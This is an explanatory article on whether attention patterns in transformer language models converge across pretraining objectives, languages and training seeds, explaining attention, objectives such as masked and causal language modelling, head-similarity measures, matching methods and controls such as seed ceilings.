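# Do attention patterns in transformer language models converge across pretraining objectives and languages?

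## Attention, training objectives and the meanings of convergence

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors and uses an operation called attention to update each vector with information from the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. Developers have trained these models on different prediction tasks and on text in many languages. Whether the resulting models distribute their attention in similar ways is an empirical question. If they do, a description of one component in one English model may also hold for other models; otherwise, researchers who want to understand how these models work inside have to study each one separately.

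### How attention works

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that these are usually common word segments, so a frequent word such as "is" often has its own token, while a rare word splits into several. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) compares training methods using the example "New York is a city", which has five tokens if each word counts as one.

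Many tokenizers also add tokens that don't stand for words. In BERT, a much-studied model from Google, [CLS] opens every input. [SEP] closes the input and also separates two texts that share it, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes. These are called delimiter tokens. With them, the example sentence reaches BERT as seven tokens.

Each token enters a layer of the network as a vector. An attention head, one of several parallel units in the layer, multiplies that vector by three learnt matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "York", the head takes the dot product of York's query with the key of every token in the sentence, which gives five scores. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output for "York" is the sum of the five value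 vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention divides dot products by √d because they tend to be large when the vectors have many dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would slow learning.

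Suppose, with invented numbers, that York's scaled scores for "New", "York", "is", "a" and "city" are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.50, 0.18, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.18. Every other token has its own set of five weights, and the resulting five-by-five matrix is the head's attention pattern on this sentence. A layer runs its heads in parallel, combines their outputs and passes the result through a small network. The next layer then repeats the process. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence yields 144 attention patterns.

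In models with bidirectional attention, each token can draw on the whole text, while in models with causal attention it can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The software enforces the causal restriction by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. With the same invented scores, a causal head would give "York" weights of 0.73 on "New" and 0.27 on itself. "New" is the first token, so all of its weight would be on itself.

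### Four pretraining objectives

A pretraining objective is the prediction task a model learns before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The loss measures the error of the model's predictions at certain positions in the text, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

Masked language modelling (MLM) is the main training objective in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). MLM picks 15% of the token positions at random. If it picks "York", the model usually receives "New [MASK] is a city" and has to predict the missing token from the context on both sides. The loss covers only the picked positions. [MASK] replaces the picked token in 80% of cases, a random token replaces it in 10%, and the original stays in the remaining 10%. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because [MASK] never occurs once the model is in use. The original BERT also learned a second task, judging from the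 final vector at [CLS] whether the second of two texts really followed the first.

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced replaced-token detection (RTD), which trains two networks. A small generator, itself a masked language model, receives "New [MASK] is a city", where the masked word is "York", and samples a word such as "Orleans". The main network, the discriminator, then receives "New Orleans is a city" and estimates whether each token is original. Its loss covers all five positions. If the generator samples "York", that token counts as original. Clark and colleagues discard the generator after training, so the remaining network has never had [MASK] in its input.

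Causal language modelling is the older task of predicting each token from only the preceding ones. The model predicts "York" from "New", then "is" from "New York", and so on. Every token is a target, and the input contains no [MASK]. GPT and its many successors use this objective.

Permutation language modelling, the objective of XLNet, keeps the step-by-step prediction but draws the order at random. The words stay in their true positions, and a mask on the attention scores controls which of them are available at each step. Yang and colleagues work through the order "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", with the last two tokens as targets. The training objectives for MLM and for XLNet are then:

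- MLM: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)
- XLNet: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

When both words of "New York" are hidden, MLM predicts each independently of the other, whereas XLNet can use "New" to predict "York". XLNet must gather context at the target position without access to the target word, so during pretraining it keeps a second set of vectors that encode the target's position but not its identity. Developers drop these vectors when they adapt the model to a task.

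| Objective | Example input | Tokens available to a position | Where the loss falls | [MASK] in the input? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLM | New [MASK] is a city | All | The picked positions, about 15% | Yes, at most picked positions |
| RTD (discriminator) | New Orleans is a city | All | Every position | No |
| Causal | New York is a city | Itself and earlier ones | Every token, predicted from those before it | No |
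| Permutation | New York is a city | Those earlier in the sampled order | The last tokens in that order, about one in six in the largest XLNet | No |

### Why the objective might change attention, and why it might not

The causal mask affects attention even before training. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens, each of the five words in the example receives a fifth of the total in a bidirectional model. In a causal model, "New" receives about 46% and "city" 4%, because every position can attend to "New" but only "city" itself can attend to "city". Some of the difference between BERT and GPT therefore comes from the mask alone, and a comparison has to account for this before attributing any difference to learning.

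The objectives also train different dependencies between words. Yang and colleagues say that an objective covers a dependency if some part of the loss rewards the model for using it. Causal training covers the dependence of "York" on "New" but never the reverse. MLM covers both over the course of training, though not when it masks both words at once. Heads will probably develop for the dependencies that are rewarded, but this reasoning can't be used to predict which head will carry a dependency or whether it will be obvious in the attention patterns.

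MLM and RTD use the same attention mask but differ in their inputs and in how many tokens the loss covers. At a [MASK] position, the model must infer the word entirely from context, whereas in RTD it sees a plausible word and has to check it against its neighbours. Clark and colleagues separated these two factors by training intermediate versions and scoring them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Their BERT baseline scored 82.2, and MLM with generator samples in place of [MASK] scored 82.4. Full RTD scored 85.0, but only 82.4 when the loss was limited to the 15% of positions selected for possible replacement. The number of tokens covered by the loss therefore affected GLUE scores much more than the use of [MASK] did. The two factors may not have the same relative effect on attention, since GLUE measures only the model's output. But the experiment does show that comparing a finished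 BERT with a finished ELECTRA mixes the effects of at least two differences in training.

Delimiters are another likely source of difference because heads often place much of their attention weight on them regardless of what the text means, a pattern known as an attention sink. BERT learns [CLS] and [SEP] during pretraining, while the original GPT, according to Devlin and colleagues, introduced its equivalents only during fine-tuning.

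Still, the models have much in common. Devlin and colleagues made their smaller BERT the same size as GPT and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. In both models, each head's attention weights for a token must sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. The statistics of the language also don't depend on the training objective. "New" is informative about "York" whether the task is to fill a gap, spot a substitute or continue the sentence, and much of the context that helps identify a word is close to it.

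Similarity also has theoretical support. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same next-token predictions must respond similarly to small changes in their input tokens. In their measurements, tokens with more influence in this sense also tend to receive more attention. However, the theorem applies to next-token predictors. An RTD model classifies tokens as "original" or "replaced", so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how it compares with GPT.

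Training on different languages raises a separate problem, because the text changes even when the objective stays the same. *A Primer on Pretrained Multilingual Language Models* (Doddapaneni, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) lists separate BERT-style models for French, Dutch, Finnish, Basque and Afrikaans, among others. The Finnish for the example sentence is "New York on kaupunki", which has no article. Counted by words, its attention pattern is a four-by-four matrix with no row or column for "a", so it can't be compared cell by cell with the English one. The survey also covers single models trained on many languages and reports no consensus on whether they learn universal patterns.

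### Four claims that share one word

Researchers who report that attention "converges" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others hold.

The weakest claim is that the same types of attention pattern occur in different models. For example, two models may both contain heads that attend to the previous token, or heads that put nearly all their attention on a delimiter. Yang and colleagues compared patterns by eye and found four typical ones in both BERT and XLNet, plus three that appeared only in XLNet. They attributed the three to XLNet's way of encoding relative positions, which is part of the architecture, not the objective. Models that share the same types can still differ in how many heads of each type they have, so one model might have two previous-token heads and another twenty.

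A stronger claim is that individual heads can be matched, so that a given head in one model has a recognisable counterpart in the other. Heads have to be paired by their patterns, because head 5 of layer 3 has no fixed meaning across training runs. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the claim. Maiorca and colleagues cite work by Brunner and colleagues showing that attention weights are not identifiable when treated as free parameters, meaning that different weights can produce the same output. For example, if the value vectors of "is" and "a" were equal, a head could shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. Training would then not favour one pattern over the other.

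"Convergence" can also mean that each token receives a similar total amount of attention in different models, summed over all heads and averaged over the attending positions. This can hold even if no heads match. Suppose "York" puts all its weight on "New" and "city" puts all its weight on "is" in one model, and the two targets are swapped in another. The totals for "New" and "is" are identical, but the two patterns disagree about every connection. Across 67 next-token models, Maiorca and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between each model's token totals and the consensus of the rest. Agreement between models of different architectures was only 0.37 on how attention is divided among heads at different depths. Models can therefore agree on which tokens receive the most attention while differing in where inside the network that attention comes from, although the second figure does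 not test whether individual heads match. Conversely, if every head had a near-identical partner in the other model, with none left over, the totals would have to agree too.

The last claim is that heads with similar attention patterns do the same work. This needs separate evidence because, in the attention formula, the weights determine only where a head reads from, while the values determine what it passes on. Two heads might have indistinguishable patterns, both attending from "York" to "New", but one could pass on that the previous word is an adjective and the other that a place name has begun. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", but they based this on inspecting attention distributions, which is evidence about patterns. To establish what a head contributes, researchers have to intervene on it, for instance by removing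 it and measuring which predictions get worse.

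## How attention patterns from two models are compared

Two attention patterns can be compared cell by cell only if their rows and columns stand for the same tokens. But two tokenizers can split the same sentence differently, and models trained on different languages may not even be given the same sentences. Researchers must also decide which heads to compare, since head numbers are arbitrary. They have workarounds for each problem, but these workarounds and the choice of similarity measure can create or hide similarity.

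### Lining up the tokens

If one tokenizer keeps "Orleans" whole and another splits it into "Or" and "leans", the sentence "New Orleans is a city" gives a five-by-five attention pattern in one model and a six-by-six pattern in the other. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, converted all patterns to whole words by summing the attention to a word's pieces and averaging the attention from them. If the attention from "New" is 0.2 to "Or" and 0.3 to "leans", the attention from "New" to "Orleans" is 0.5. If the attention to "New" is 0.6 from "Or" and 0.2 from "leans", the attention from "Orleans" to "New" is 0.4. Averaging the attention from the pieces keeps each word's weights summing to one. If it were summed instead, the weights from "Orleans" would add up to two.

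Converting attention to the word level can make identical heads look different. For example, two models may each have a head that always attends to the previous token, but only one model splits "Orleans" into "Or" and "leans". In that model, "Or" attends to "New" and "leans" attends to "Or", so at the word level "Orleans" puts half its weight on "New" and half on itself. In the other model, "Orleans" puts all its weight on "New". Rare words cause most of these differences because tokenizers split them most often. The problem doesn't arise when the models share a tokenizer.

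Maiorca and colleagues compared models character by character. They used the total attention each token receives, rather than whole attention patterns, and assigned each token's total to every character it covers. This gives two series of the same length even if the models' tokenizers differ, and the comparison includes only characters that every model processed. Delimiter tokens such as [CLS] cover no characters of the text, so this kind of projection leaves them out. That is convenient for questions about words, but it hides any difference in how much attention the models give to delimiters.

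For two languages, the usual remedy is parallel text, meaning sentences that translate each other. With "New York is a city" and the Finnish "New York on kaupunki", a researcher could delete the English row and column for "a" and rescale the remaining weights. York's weights from the earlier example, 0.50, 0.18, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.18, would become 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. Matching the words is harder when the word order differs or one word corresponds to several.

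*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares attention by grammatical component instead of aligning individual words. It measures how much attention a multilingual model gives at each layer to components such as subjects, verbs and connectives in matched Chinese and English samples. The paper attributes some of the similarity it finds to the samples, which correspond closely in meaning and syntax. Attention may therefore be less similar on ordinary Chinese and English text.

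Researchers can also compare the models without shared text, using summary statistics such as the average weight each head puts on the previous token. But this can only support the weakest claim of convergence, that the same types of head occur in both models.

### Measuring the similarity of two heads

Once the tokens line up, let A and B be the patterns of two heads on the same text of n tokens, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight token i puts on token j. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, flatten each matrix into one list of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

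cos(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0, when no cell has a nonzero weight in both heads, and 1, when their attention patterns are identical.

Wu and colleagues compared heads one row at a time and then averaged over all words. One of their measures is the Pearson correlation. For a word whose weights are a₁, …, aₙ in one head and b₁, …, bₙ in the other, it is

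r(a, b) = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)(bⱼ − 1/n) / (√Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² · √Σⱼ (bⱼ − 1/n)²)

This is the cosine after subtracting the average weight, which is always 1/n because the row sums to one. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two rows as probability distributions and measures how far each lies from their average, m = (a + b)/2:

JS(a, b) = ½ Σⱼ aⱼ log₂(aⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ bⱼ log₂(bⱼ/mⱼ)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when two rows are identical and 1 when no token receives attention weight in both.

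All of these scores depend on the length of the text. Consider two heads in a causal model. One always attends to the previous token and the other always attends to the first token, each with weight 1. The first token can attend only to itself. On four tokens their patterns are:

| Attending token | Previous-token head | First-token head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
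| 3 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 |

The heads agree in row 1, where only the first token is available, and in row 2, where the previous token is the first token. They differ in every later row, so the numerator of the cosine is 2. Each matrix contains n ones, so both square roots in the denominator equal √n, and the cosine is 2/n.

| Measure | 4 tokens | 50 tokens | Identical heads |
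| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of flattened matrices | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation, averaged over rows | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over rows | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0 |

Short texts can make attention heads look more alike than they are. On four tokens, two heads that follow unrelated rules have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. When Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, similarity between reruns fell sharply, which they attributed to more varied interactions between tokens. But the cosine of the two heads in this example would fall from 0.40 to 0.04 over the same range, so some of the drop could come from how cosine depends on text length.

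Heads with different attention patterns can have a high cosine on short texts, and longer texts only partly fix this. A causal head that spreads its weight evenly over the available tokens has a cosine of 0.72 with the previous-token head on 4 tokens and still 0.30 on 50. Attention sinks can also inflate the cosine, because large weights dominate it. Suppose two heads both put 0.9 of a token's weight on the first token and the remaining 0.1 on different words. Their cosine for that row is 0.99, even though they have no overlap outside the sink. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10, which reflects the difference somewhat better but is still much closer to the value for identical rows than to the value for unrelated ones.

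### Matching heads and comparing whole layers

The usual answer to arbitrary head numbers is a best-match search. Bali and colleagues take a head in one model and compute its cosine with every head in the same layer of another, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. They keep the highest average:

sᵢ = maxⱼ (1/P) Σₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p))

Here P is the number of prompts, and Aᵢ(p) and Bⱼ(p) are the patterns of head i in the first model and head j in the second on prompt p. Averaging before taking the maximum gives each head a single partner across all prompts. A looser version of the search allows candidate partners from every layer.

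A head's best-match score is high if at least one candidate resembles it, and several heads can share the same match. For example, layer A might have one previous-token head and one first-token head, while layer B, in another model, has two previous-token heads. When B's heads are matched to A's, both score 1, so the average is 1. When A's heads are matched to B's on 50 tokens, the previous-token head scores 1 and the first-token head scores 0.04, so the average is 0.52. A strict one-to-one pairing, which the Hungarian algorithm can find, would average 0.52 in both directions. Bali and colleagues present their best-match search as a way to avoid that pairing step. The search can show that a head has a counterpart, but not that two layers have the same number of heads of each type.

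Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without pairing any heads. To apply it to attention, Wu and colleagues built a matrix X for one layer, with a row for every pair of words in the same sentence and a column for every head. They built Y in the same way for the other layer and subtracted each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY captures how strongly one head in the first layer varies together with one head in the second, so the numerator includes every possible pair. The denominator corrects for how the heads vary within their own layers. With a single head in each layer, CKA is just the square of the Pearson correlation over all cells. For the two-head layers in the example above, it is 0.71 in either direction.

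CKA is high only when the two sets of heads are similar as a whole. If two layers of 12 unrelated heads have one head in common, and all heads vary equally, CKA is 1/12, or about 0.08. A best-match search gives the shared head a score of 1, so it stands out in the head-by-head results. Averaging the best-match scores over the layer also dilutes this match, but less than CKA does, because each of the other 11 heads still gets its best score among 12 candidates. Wu and colleagues saw this kind of contrast between released models, whose best-match similarity under the Jensen–Shannon measure was higher than their CKA.

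Conversely, CKA can be high even when no individual head has a close partner, because it doesn't change if a rotation mixes the columns of X. High CKA is therefore evidence that two layers contain similar attention patterns collectively, but only weak evidence that a particular head in one model can be found in the other.

Some methods combine heads instead of comparing them individually. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) averages the heads in each layer and then averages the layers, which gives one map per model and text. It also multiplies the maps of different layers to represent attention that passes through two or more steps. Maiorca and colleagues also merge all heads in their token totals, and they group heads into ten bands of relative depth to compare how attention is divided among them. Averages like these can be compared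 between models of any size, but they lose all information about individual heads.

### Controls

How much a raw similarity of 0.7 means depends on the scores the same procedure gives for models that have learnt nothing in common and for models that have learnt the same thing as closely as training allows.

**Removing the effect of position.** The causal mask alone gives early words more total attention. Any two causal heads that spread attention evenly rank the words in the same order, so their totals have a rank correlation of 1 before either model has learnt anything. Maiorca and colleagues correct for this by converting each document's values to ranks, dividing the document into 50 equal stretches and subtracting each stretch's average. The correlation then depends on whether a word receives more attention than its neighbours. The correction also removes anything the models have learnt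 about position, so it suits questions about content.

Another check is to compare one model's attention on a document with the other model's attention on an unrelated document. Any remaining similarity must come from something generic, such as the causal mask or an attention sink at the first token. Maiorca and colleagues include this control in their main test and find that agreement on unrelated documents is close to zero. Liang and colleagues use the same idea in a retrieval task. They use SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, to compare one model's attention map of a text with the other model's maps of all the texts, then check whether the same text ranks first. Success means that maps of the same text are more alike than maps of different texts, but they may still not be very similar.

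For individual heads this control can be too strict. A previous-token head produces the same pattern on every text of a given length, so two models' previous-token heads match as well on different documents as on the same one. This match is real but doesn't depend on what the text says. Failing the control is therefore evidence against a claim that two models attend to the same content, but not against a claim that both contain previous-token heads.

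Comparing trained models with untrained ones shows how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. Before training, the scores that enter the softmax are often small, which makes attention nearly uniform, so two untrained causal heads can have attention patterns with a cosine similarity close to 1. Wu and colleagues made this comparison only for representations, the vectors that each layer computes, and found that even untrained models resembled models from their own family more than models from other families. For attention, Maiorca and colleagues found almost no agreement between an untrained model and trained ones after removing the effect of position. Liang and colleagues instead perturbed the parameters of trained models, and the similarity between the models' averaged attention maps disappeared.

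**Correcting for the best of many candidates.** The highest of 12 chance similarities will usually be well above the average one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse this problem for searches over pairs of layers. If chance similarities have mean μ and their upper tail falls off at least as fast as a normal curve of width σ, the expected maximum of M of them is at most

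μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. The argument is about maxima in general, so it applies to heads too. Searching all 144 heads of the smaller BERT instead of the 12 in one layer raises √(log M) by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The real inflation is smaller when many candidates resemble one another. Bali and colleagues did get slightly higher scores when they widened the search to all layers, and gave the larger pool of candidates as the reason.

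Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the entire search on mismatched data. They shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other, search again for the maximum, and repeat the procedure many times. With 199 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the cut-off c is the 190th-lowest of the 200 scores, counting the real one. The corrected score is

max{(T − c) / (1 − c), 0}

where T is the real maximum. If T is 0.80 and c is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.50. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and specifies that each shuffle must be identical for all layers of a model, so that the layers still correspond to each other and only the link between the two models breaks.

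Both papers deal with representations, so applying the method to attention takes some care. Shuffled patterns can be compared only if all the texts have the same number of tokens. Shuffling also amounts to repeating the different-document control, so a genuine pair of previous-token heads would get a corrected score of zero. Searching the same number of heads in an untrained model is a useful second check because it keeps the text fixed.

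Gröger and colleagues show that CKA is above zero by chance even for unrelated data, and that this bias grows with the ratio of columns to rows. With attention, there are only as many columns as heads, often 12 or 16, while a single 50-word sentence supplies 2,500 rows. The bias should therefore be small unless the comparison uses very little text, although rows from the same sentence are not independent.

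Two training runs that differ only in the random seed don't produce identical attention patterns, so agreement between different models should be compared with the agreement between such reruns, called the seed ceiling, rather than with a perfect score. Maiorca and colleagues compared their agreement of 0.87 with the 0.94 they measured among ten reruns of Pythia-410M, an open causal model with about 410 million parameters. A ceiling is valid only for the measure and texts used to compute it, and in the Pythia models it also varied with model size. A model and its fine-tuned copy can exceed the ceiling, because the copy starts from trained weights. Without reruns, a score of 0.7 between BERT and GPT could mean that the training objective changed the attention patterns, or that two BERT runs would also have reached only 0.7.

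## Repeated runs of the same model

The random seed determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training texts. When two runs use the same objective, language, data and architecture and differ only in their seed, any difference between their attention patterns is due to chance. The size of this difference determines the seed ceiling.

### How well heads match between runs

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 causal models to measure how much runs of the same model differ by chance. They varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimizer, and whether each layer kept the small network that normally follows attention. They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. They also trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters, five times with each of the two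 optimizers on 9 billion tokens.

For each configuration, the same-layer best-match search compared one run with every other run on 100 short prompts. A head's stability is its best-match score averaged over the other runs. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, mean stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and the last layers were more stable than the middle ones. In the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model. Deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers.

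Several heads can match the same partner, so the score of 1.0 for layer 1 doesn't mean that each of its eight heads has its own counterpart in every rerun. Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within a single run and found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while middle-layer heads are the most distinct. If the heads in a layer are nearly interchangeable, they will all score well against any rerun that has even one such head. The lower scores in the middle layers could therefore mean that training is less reproducible there, or that those layers have more kinds of head to match. Pairing the heads one-to-one would help to distinguish these explanations.

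The score of 0.70 is ambiguous too. A head could average 0.70 by matching perfectly in half of the reruns and at only 0.4 in the other half, or by matching at about 0.70 in all of them. Its counterpart may also exist in a different layer. When Bali and colleagues searched all layers, most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, although middle-layer heads matched neighbouring layers more often. Scores rose only slightly, so displaced heads explain little of the dip.

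All of these scores come from short texts. When Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 passages to six lengths, they saw a drop on the longer prompts, and the middle layers were especially unstable. Therefore, 0.70 can't serve as the ceiling for a comparison that uses documents of several hundred tokens.

### Large weights and the choice of optimizer

Bali and colleagues looked for properties of a layer that go along with low stability, and found that layers with larger query weights (the matrices that turn each token's vector into a query) tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, with a median of −0.69 and a range from −0.03 to −0.96. For the 2-layer models the correlation is uninformative, since two points always lie on a line.

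Large query weights may make training less reproducible, but they can also lower the cosine without changing which word each head scores highest. Suppose one head gives "New" a score of 1 and every other word in "New York is a city" a score of 0, while another head gives the 1 to "city". After the softmax, each head puts 0.40 of its attention on its top-scoring word and 0.15 on each of the others, and the cosine between the two rows is 0.74. If the query weights in both heads are three times as large, the top score rises to 3 and that word receives 0.83 of the attention. The cosine drops to 0.11 because the sharper attention increases the effect of the heads having different top-scoring words, even though those words are the same as before.

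Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training, with AdamW, which adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at every step. They tried AdamW because they suspected that growing weights cause some of the instability. It clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but made little difference to ordinary models with two or four layers. It also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, hardly changed.

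Bali and colleagues conclude that AdamW makes attention heads more reproducible. It may, but smaller query weights would also spread attention more evenly and raise the cosine similarity between heads that still attend most to different words. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW shrinks the heads' outputs, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out this alternative. A rank correlation within each row of the attention matrix would be a useful check, because it doesn't depend on how sharp the attention is.

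Under either explanation, two models can predict text equally well and still have different seed ceilings because of one training setting. If only one of two released models used weight decay, a difference in their attention may have nothing to do with whether they were trained to predict masked words or to detect replaced tokens.

### Whether the unstable heads matter

In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be the more important ones, which makes their instability more of a concern. Bali and colleagues measured importance by setting the output of one head at a time to zero and recording how much the perplexity rose. They then correlated this rise with stability across the heads of each layer, and the correlations became more negative with depth.

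The evidence for this is weak. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations for individual layers as small and somewhat noisy, and each is calculated from the 8, 12 or 16 heads in one layer of a single run. With eight heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's abstract says that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their peers. Its ICML lay summary limits this to "some deeper layers", which fits the data better. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the unstable heads can be ignored.

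The runs agree more closely on the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, than on individual heads. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to a similar total. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with best-match cosine, so the size of the gap between the two scores has no clear meaning.

Other components vary between runs as well. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds and found that only 1–5% consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) left the language model unchanged and retrained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a language model's internal vectors down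 into features that people can interpret. In one case, with Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. This is evidence about the reliability of a research tool, and it can't show whether attention heads recur when the language model itself is retrained.

### When and where a type of head appears

Best-match scores cover every head but don't identify what any of them attends to. The alternative is to follow one known type of head through training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this for previous-token heads, which he calls "1-back" heads. He first distinguishes five ways, or axes of correspondence, in which components of two models might be the same:

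| Axis | What the two models have in common |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | Both contain a component that does a given job, wherever it is |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

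Trott regards the functional axis as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the other four as additional evidence. His experiment tests the developmental and positional axes. It uses nine runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For a head with pattern A on a sentence of n tokens, the 1-back score is the average weight that each token puts on the one before it:

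R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁, for i from 2 to n

At each point in training, Trott recorded the highest score among all of a model's heads. This score began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, in models of every size. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, even if one levels off much higher. The shared starting point of the rise is better evidence, because the measure doesn't require it. There were also systematic differences between sizes, with larger models showing a slightly earlier, steeper rise and a higher peak score. Some of the higher peak is expected, since the score is a maximum over heads and larger Pythia models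 have more heads.

Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Such a difference between two released models could therefore be due to the seed alone. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compared head positions across runs of video generation models. In two runs with 760 million parameters, five selected heads matched in both layer and head number, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. All five were in the first layer, and within that layer the head numbers overlapped no more than expected by chance, so the result is evidence of agreement only on the layer.

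Trott notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. A head's attention pattern and its function can develop at different times during training. According to *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), some heads in a Pythia model had previous-token patterns after 1 billion tokens, but removing them did not yet cause the loss of accuracy expected of working heads. In OLMo 1B, an open model from another developer, removing a group of heads after 2 billion tokens reduced accuracy far more than removing comparison heads did, even though the group had not yet developed the first-token pattern the study used to identify it. Finding that a pattern forms at similar times across runs is therefore not enough to show that the function does too.

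Different types of head also appear at very different times. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters through training. Xu tracked first-token heads, which create attention sinks, and induction heads, which help the model continue repeated sequences. If "New York" occurred earlier in a text and "New" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "York", which helps the model predict that word. Xu classed a head by the kind of token it favours most, provided that this token receives at least 30 times the attention of an average one, but required 50 times for counting induction heads.

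| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens before three induction heads are present | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion or fewer |
| Tokens before half of all heads are first-token heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| First-token heads at the end of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |
| Overlap of earliest and final induction heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

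The token counts are approximate because Xu could examine at most ten saved versions of each model. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so only about a third of the induction heads were the same at both times. In OLMo, this was because new induction heads formed later, but in the other two models some early induction heads lost the pattern. One head in OLMoE initially gave the induction target 165 times the average attention, but only 3 times the average by the end. In contrast, heads that became first-token heads remained so.

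Each of Xu's models is a single run, and they differ in data and architecture, so the study can't provide a seed ceiling. It does show that the stage of training matters. If a head can change its role within one run, comparing two models that stopped at different stages mixes the effect of training length with their other differences. Bali and colleagues' scores may also not apply to released models, because their runs ended after 2 or 9 billion tokens, when first-token heads were still rare in the models Xu followed. Sinks inflate the cosine, so reruns trained for longer might look more alike. This is a guess, since token counts may not carry over between models of such different sizes.

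### What a difference between models has to exceed

Suppose a comparison of two objectives gives a best-match score of 0.70 in every layer. That score would be 0.30 below the stability that Bali and colleagues measured in layer 1 of their 8-layer model, but no lower than the stability they measured in layer 5. A single average over the model would hide this difference, so each layer needs its own ceiling, meaning the score between repeated runs of the same model. The ceiling must be computed with the same measure and texts as the comparison, and from models of similar size, training length and optimizer settings. Maiorca and colleagues found ceilings from 0.78 to 0.95 across five sizes of Pythia for the total attention each token receives.

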